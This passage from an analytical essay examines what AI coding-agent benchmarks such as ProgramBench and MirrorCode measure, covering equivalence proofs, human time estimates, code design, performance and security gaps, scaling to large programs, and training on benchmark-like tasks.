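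Several projects have parts of such a system. ProgramGym's analyst searches for differences to help the agent improve its program, not to grade it. Bun's reviewers looked for mistakes in the new code. *DiffTestGen* (2026) uses a language model to write tests that expose differences in a program's behaviour after a change.

*No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (2026) describes the closest thing to an adversarial tester for finished reimplementations. In its SafeLibs project, agents rebuilt 24 widely used C libraries in Rust, including the image library libpng. The agents were told about earlier security flaws, other than memory errors, and instructed to avoid them. Another agent, also given details of the old flaws, then searched each new library. A single search of each library found, on average, more than one reintroduced vulnerability. This suggests the method can work, but finding known types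 of security flaw is easier than finding any difference in output.

A tester that finds no faults may have missed some, just as models' tests missed many in TestSuiteBench. Egashira and colleagues also found that models tended to do worse on longer specifications, so a tester may be least reliable on the largest programs. If the tester and the coding agent are related models, they may overlook the same cases. Switching to a stronger tester would also make new scores incomparable with old ones.

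A strong tester, by contrast, would fail almost every candidate, because it could quickly find differences such as the order of ties in `tally` or a corrected spelling mistake in seqtk's help text. The builder would then have to specify which differences count, a judgement that Yang and colleagues tried to avoid. A more informative score might be the cost of finding the first important difference. A program that passes a $50 search is probably better than one that fails after 50 cents, even if neither is perfect.

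### Proving that two programs match

These methods can all miss faults because they try only some of the possible inputs. A formal proof covers every input, but no method can produce one for every pair of programs. Developers write these proofs in a precise language, and a program called a proof assistant checks each step.

The best-known success is CompCert, a C compiler. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) lists it among the first large pieces of software with a machine-checked proof of correctness. Csmith's developers tried and failed to break it using about six years of processor time, according to a passage quoted in *a clever way to find compiler bugs* (2019). But the proof took a lot of work, and has eight times as many lines as the compiler itself, according to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025).

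Language models may greatly reduce this effort. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that they are well suited to writing proofs because the checker rejects any invalid proof, so it doesn't matter if a model sometimes writes nonsense. Kim, Ryu and Hong (2026) apply this idea to translated programs in *C-to-Rust Translation Validation at the LLVM IR Level via AI-Assisted Refinement Proof*. Their tool, R2C2, compiles the C program and its Rust translation into LLVM IR, an intermediate language that compilers for both languages use. Agents then write a proof that the Rust program can do only what the C program could do. Where the two languages store data differently, as with a C array and a Rust vector, the proof treats both as the same abstract list.

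R2C2 proved 486 of 519 translations correct, found three to be wrong and left the other 30 undecided. The average cost was $2.91 and the average time was 23.3 minutes. Two earlier tools had missed the three errors. One of those tools checks loops and recursion only up to a fixed limit.

These proofs don't guarantee that a translation will pass a behavioural test. In C, some mistakes, such as reading past the end of an array, have undefined results. If the original makes such a mistake on some input, the proof allows the translation to do anything on that input, but a benchmark might require whatever the original printed. The proofs also depend on the formal descriptions of LLVM IR and the library functions being accurate.

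The larger obstacle is that current tools can handle only limited kinds of programs. R2C2 is limited to programs with one public function, and its most realistic example is a small image compression library. *Heimdall* (2026) proves equivalence for eBPF programs, which are usually short and run inside the Linux kernel. The median ProgramBench program has thousands of lines, and a proof would have to cover how it reads files, interprets options and formats its output.

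Differences in language and design add to the difficulty. Kim and colleagues can use LLVM IR because common compilers for both C and Rust produce it, but many ProgramBench candidates are in Python, whose standard implementation does not produce it. For larger programs, Kim and colleagues suggest comparing corresponding functions one pair at a time, but an agent that has never seen the original source may divide the program into functions so differently that none match.

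Most candidates are also probably not equivalent to their reference programs. Even the best versions of gotree failed a test, so they cannot be proved equivalent. At most, a prover could produce an input for which the two programs' outputs differ, and differential testing can often find one with much less effort.

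## What the scores say about engineering ability

If the tests are fair and nobody cheated, a high score means the agent can rebuild existing programs. How well it measures general software engineering ability depends on how much work a rebuild takes and how closely that work resembles the other work engineers do.

### How long a person would take

The claim that models can do weeks of human work is based on estimates such as the 2 to 17 weeks for gotree. Epoch AI introduces this range on its benchmark page with "We believe" and gives no calculation. In *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, an Epoch AI podcast from before the benchmark's release, MirrorCode's main developer, Tom Adamczewski, said that the project's human time estimates "are guesses" with no data behind them. He gave the example of a program that converts CommonMark, a simple text format, into web pages. The original has about 16,000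 lines of C. He guessed that an experienced engineer without AI would need multiple weeks, but called this extremely speculative.

The gotree range runs from two to 17 weeks, or 80 to 680 hours at 40 hours a week, so the top is 8.5 times the bottom. An engineer who wrote as much code as the original would need to write 1,600 lines a day to finish in two weeks, while also working out how more than 40 commands behave. Over 17 weeks, the rate would be about 190 lines a day. Two weeks therefore seems possible only for a very fast engineer or a much shorter program.

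Claude Opus 4.7 was faster and cheaper than an engineer anywhere in the range. It took 14 hours, so it was between 6 and 49 times as fast. It cost $251, and an engineer who needed only 80 hours would have to work for about $3 an hour to match that. But the task counts as "months of work" only if the upper part of the range is right, and there is no more evidence for that part than for the lower part.

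A human baseline could narrow the range, but the engineer who attempted MirrorCode tasks for this purpose has not publicly said how many hours they took. The engineer also recalled no perfect score, and the time a person would need depends on the pass rate required. Writing a useful version of gotree might take a few weeks, and passing the last few dozen tests might take as long again. A good baseline would record the time taken to reach several pass rates. It should also account for the model's likely advantage of having seen gotree's source code in training, since a person who had read the code would be faster too.

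The time a human would need to do the work is also different from the time AI saves. In another study, Epoch AI had language models estimate how long an experienced engineer without AI would need for each change that 41 core contributors made to OpenAI's public Codex repository. In the second quarter of 2026, 8% of contributors' days contained work that the models estimated would take more than 24 hours, up from 2% a year earlier. Epoch AI treats these estimates as an upper bound on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built it differently. The same applies to gotree, because it is free to download and hardly anyone would spend weeks rewriting it.

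### A specification that never changes

Epoch AI describes the original program, its documentation and the example tests as together acting as a precise specification. Ordinary development rarely starts with one. For example, a developer building a word counter for a client may wonder whether "well-known" is one word or two. An agent rebuilding `tally` can find out in milliseconds by running the original, which gives the same result every time. A client may never have thought about the question, and may change their answer after seeing the first results. Once people use the tool, somebody also has to fix its bugs and add features without breaking their scripts. In both ProgramBench and MirrorCode, the agent's work ends when it submits the program.

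Clark thinks the agents' ability to make sense of an unfamiliar program matters more than their coding. He slightly overstates the difficulty when he describes them as working "purely through input-output access", because MirrorCode's agents also have documentation and visible tests. Still, many engineers have to find out how undocumented systems behave as part of their jobs.

The tasks resemble some real engineering work, despite the objection that they are unrealistic. A company that moves an old program to a new language, or replaces a supplier's product, often wants exactly the behaviour it already has. The rewrite of Bun in Rust was a job of this kind. Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch AI's benchmarking team, argues in the same podcast that a benchmark result should be read narrowly. He takes a good MirrorCode score to mean that models can build that sort of software, up to a certain complexity,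 for someone who has a clear specification or test suite. He thinks this is worth knowing for its own sake.

In 2020, Adamczewski would have expected models that answered half the questions in GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, to affect the economy much more than they did. He suspects that long real-world tasks may involve something inherently difficult to capture in a benchmark.

Burnham's narrow reading seems right, but even a port differs from these benchmarks. A company porting its own software usually has the source code, which makes the job easier. It also has to decide which old bugs to keep, switch its users over, and maintain the new version for years. A high score is good evidence that an agent can write the new version, but little evidence that it can do these other tasks.

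Some newer benchmarks take away the convenient specification. In *$\tau^\tau$-Bench* (2026), the developer gets a business's records instead of a reference program and must work out from them how to build an AI agent for that business. Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ICAE-Bench*, start with real open-source projects, as ProgramBench does, but give the agent an incomplete description. They build each of their 480 tasks in three main steps:

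1. They write a full requirements document and a set of behavioural tests from the original project.
2. They remove some of the requirements from the document and store them separately. There are three levels of vagueness for the same task.
3. They set up a simulated user, a program that answers the agent's questions from the stored requirements and can't invent new ones.

Across six models and two scaffolds, agents did best when they had the full document, and asking questions made up only part of the difference when they didn't. Agents that uncovered more of the missing requirements didn't necessarily pass more tests. Peng and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty was remembering what the user had said and turning it into a program that worked as a whole. This weakness could easily go undetected in a MirrorCode score, because an agent that forgets a detail there can run the reference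 program again.

However, the requirements in *ICAE-Bench* are incomplete but fixed. The simulated user never changes them, and the tests stay the same throughout. To test changing requirements, a benchmark builder could take an agent's finished `tally` and ask for hyphenated words to count as two. New tests would check the change, and the old tests would check everything else. After 20 such requests, the results would also give some evidence of how well the agent had organised its code.

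### Less code or worse design?

Behavioural tests give the same result for tidy and untidy code, so Yang, Lieret and colleagues examined the code separately. They compared the original programs with the candidates that passed at least 75% of ProgramBench's tests, which came from 207 runs on 88 tasks. The median candidate had 1,173 lines and three files, compared with 3,068 lines and fifteen files for the originals. In 67% of the runs, the candidate's folders were less deeply nested than the original's.

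The candidates had far fewer functions. The originals differ between rows because each model passed the 75% mark on different tasks:

| Model | Functions, candidate | Functions, original | Lines per function, candidate | Lines per function, original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39 | 133 | 29 | 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 44 | 182 | 35 | 24 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10 | 63 | 42 | 26 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9 | 88 | 26 | 24 |

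Yang, Lieret and colleagues see meaningful gaps in how models make architectural decisions, but some of the difference between the agents' code and the originals has simpler explanations. A candidate that fails a quarter of the tests may lack whole features, which makes its code shorter. Agents often chose Python, which tends to need fewer lines than C or Go. The originals may also contain code added over the years for old systems and rare situations that no test covers.

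Writing less code only partly explains why the agents used fewer files. Dividing median lines by median files gives roughly 205 lines per file for the originals and 390 for the agents' programs. At the originals' rate, the agents' median of 1,173 lines would fill about six files, but they used three. Opus 4.7's functions were only 16% longer than the originals', which suggests that it mostly wrote less code. Gemini 3.1 Pro's were 62% longer, which is stronger evidence that it divided its programs up too little.

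Putting most of the code in a few files isn't necessarily bad design. A program of 1,000 lines can be readable in one file, and the human author of seqtk put nearly all of it in `seqtk.c`. Having few files becomes a problem when the program grows or several people have to change it at once. Agents get no credit in ProgramBench's score for preparing for that, so their choices may reflect the task more than their ability. The direct test would be to have other engineers or agents add a feature to both the candidate and the original, then compare the time taken and the number of new bugs. Ideally, the candidates would pass every test, but in May 2026 none did.

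*ICAE-Bench* includes scores for design quality and for structural similarity to the original project. The similarity score could presumably penalise an agent for a different layout that works just as well.

### Speed, memory and security

Yang, Lieret and colleagues acknowledge that a candidate program could pass their tests while running orders of magnitude more slowly than the original or using far more memory. The same is true of MirrorCode, because it compares only the printed text.

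Small test files make such a fault hard to notice. Suppose a version of `tally` keeps its words in a plain list and searches the list from the beginning for every word it reads. A file with 1,000 words, 500 of them different, needs at most 500,000 comparisons, which takes a moment. A collection of books with 10 million words, 200,000 of them different, could need up to 2 trillion comparisons and take hours. A version with a better data structure would process the same collection in seconds, but both versions could get a perfect score on small files.

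People use some of ProgramBench's target programs largely because they are fast. The search tool ripgrep and the compression tool zstd both have slower alternatives that do much the same job. A slow copy of either would count as a successful reimplementation under the benchmark's rules, but it would be of little use.

A benchmark could measure speed fairly easily by comparing each candidate with the reference program. The grader could run both on a few large files and fail any candidate that took, say, ten times as long. The limit would have to allow for normal variation in running times, and it would have to be looser in MirrorCode, where the assigned language may be slower than the original's.

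Security is harder to grade, and neither benchmark measures it. Ordinary tests don't include the unexpected inputs that an attacker looks for. For example, a version of `tally` written as a shell script might insert the file name directly into a command. It would work on `words.txt`, but if a file name contained a semicolon and a second command, the script could run that command too. This risk is realistic because agents wrote 6% of their ProgramBench candidates in shell languages. The old vulnerabilities that reappeared in SafeLibs' rebuilt C libraries also suggest that agents don't reliably avoid security flaws, even after a warning.

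### Do the results hold for larger programs?

RepoMod-Bench, from February 2026, gives the clearest figures on project size. Agents averaged 91.3% on projects below 10,000 lines, 15.3% on those above 50,000, and 66.9% on those in between. Li and colleagues call this decline a "scaling collapse".

The first average comes from only three projects, one of which is a 14-line web service. Four agents attempted each project. Ten of the twelve results were perfect, one was 95.9%, and one was zero. Without the zero, the average would be 99.6%.

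Single mistakes also had a large effect in the middle group. One agent's version of tokei, which counts lines of code, was off by one in its line counts and failed 96% of the tests. One agent's version of charcoal-cli passed 0.5% of the tests because a syntax error prevented it from starting, while another agent's version passed 99.5%. The average for this group therefore depends more on whether the agents noticed one serious bug than on how much of each program they had rebuilt.

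Among the large projects, line count was a poor guide to difficulty. Two agents with Claude Opus 4.5 passed about half of the tests for the data tool jq, which has 147,000 lines, but no agent passed more than 9.1% for the accounting program ledger, which has 50,000. Specialised knowledge probably mattered too. The calculator qalculate needs an engine for symbolic mathematics, and no agent built more than basic arithmetic. Clark lists another mathematics package, giac_subset, and the email authentication library mailauth among the MirrorCode targets that agents found hardest.

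Li and colleagues attribute the collapse to how hard it is to understand how thousands of files fit together. That may be part of the cause, but their agents often gave up too early to have run into it. One agent wrote 773 lines to replace uncrustify, a code formatter with 162,000 lines, and its version passed none of the tests.

Later results are much better. In June 2026, Opus 4.7 rebuilt the 61,000-line language pkl in MirrorCode without seeing the source code, which agents in RepoMod-Bench could read. According to Clark, 21 of the 25 MirrorCode targets had at least one run that passed more than 99% of the tests. These are the best of many runs with large budgets, so they can't be compared directly with an average from runs that mostly lasted less than 40 minutes, but they do show that 15.3% was not a fixed limit.

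The October leaderboard figure for ProgramBench suggests the same thing. If Claude Opus 5.5 really passed at least 95% of the tests on 141 of the 200 tasks, at least 41 of those 141 programs are at or above the median length of 8,635 lines, because only 100 of the 200 can be in the shorter half. The figure doesn't show how it did on the largest programs, such as PHP and FFmpeg.

Passing simple tests may also be weaker evidence that a program works if the program is large. In *SpecBench*, where only the hidden tests combine features, the gap between visible and hidden pass rates grew by 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code size. The same applies to an agent's own checks of each feature, even if the agent isn't trying to cheat.

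### Training on the same kind of task

When ProgramBench appeared, models had probably had little practice at rebuilding programs from an executable, so a good score was some evidence of general skill. It is weaker evidence if a model has trained on the task. Yang, Bao and colleagues built ProgramGym, a training environment for this task, and the ProgramBench paper points out that its own method can also produce training data.

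Such training may make a model better at dividing up a large program or designing experiments, which would help with other work. It may also teach the model habits suited to the format, such as reading every help page before writing code, and what test-writing agents like to test. ProgramGym's test writers worked on one part of a program at a time, and 69% of these assignments included tests of help text. An agent trained there could learn to copy help messages perfectly before working on anything else. An agent with similar instructions wrote ProgramBench's test suites, so this habit would raise the trained agent's ProgramBench score without making it a better engineer.

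The ProgramGym results don't fully separate these possibilities. If fine-tuning mostly taught the model the staged workflow's working habits, those habits could be useful elsewhere. Yang, Bao and colleagues describe their environments as turning agents from "compliant code editors into active software engineers", but better scores on ProgramBench alone can't establish that.

After such training, a rising score still shows that the model is getting better at rebuilding command-line programs, as long as the benchmark's own programs stay out of the training data. That improvement matters to anyone who wants a program ported, but the rising score is weaker evidence of progress on tasks unlike those in the training.

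Researchers could find out how far the improvement extends by testing a model, before and after the training, on different work such as fixing bugs in existing software or building from the vague requests in *ICAE-Bench*. If those scores also rose, the model would have learned something more general. The comparison is harder for commercial models, whose training is mostly secret. Burnham notes in Epoch AI's podcast that even simultaneous progress on two unrelated benchmarks could mean that a company happened to buy training environments resembling one of them.
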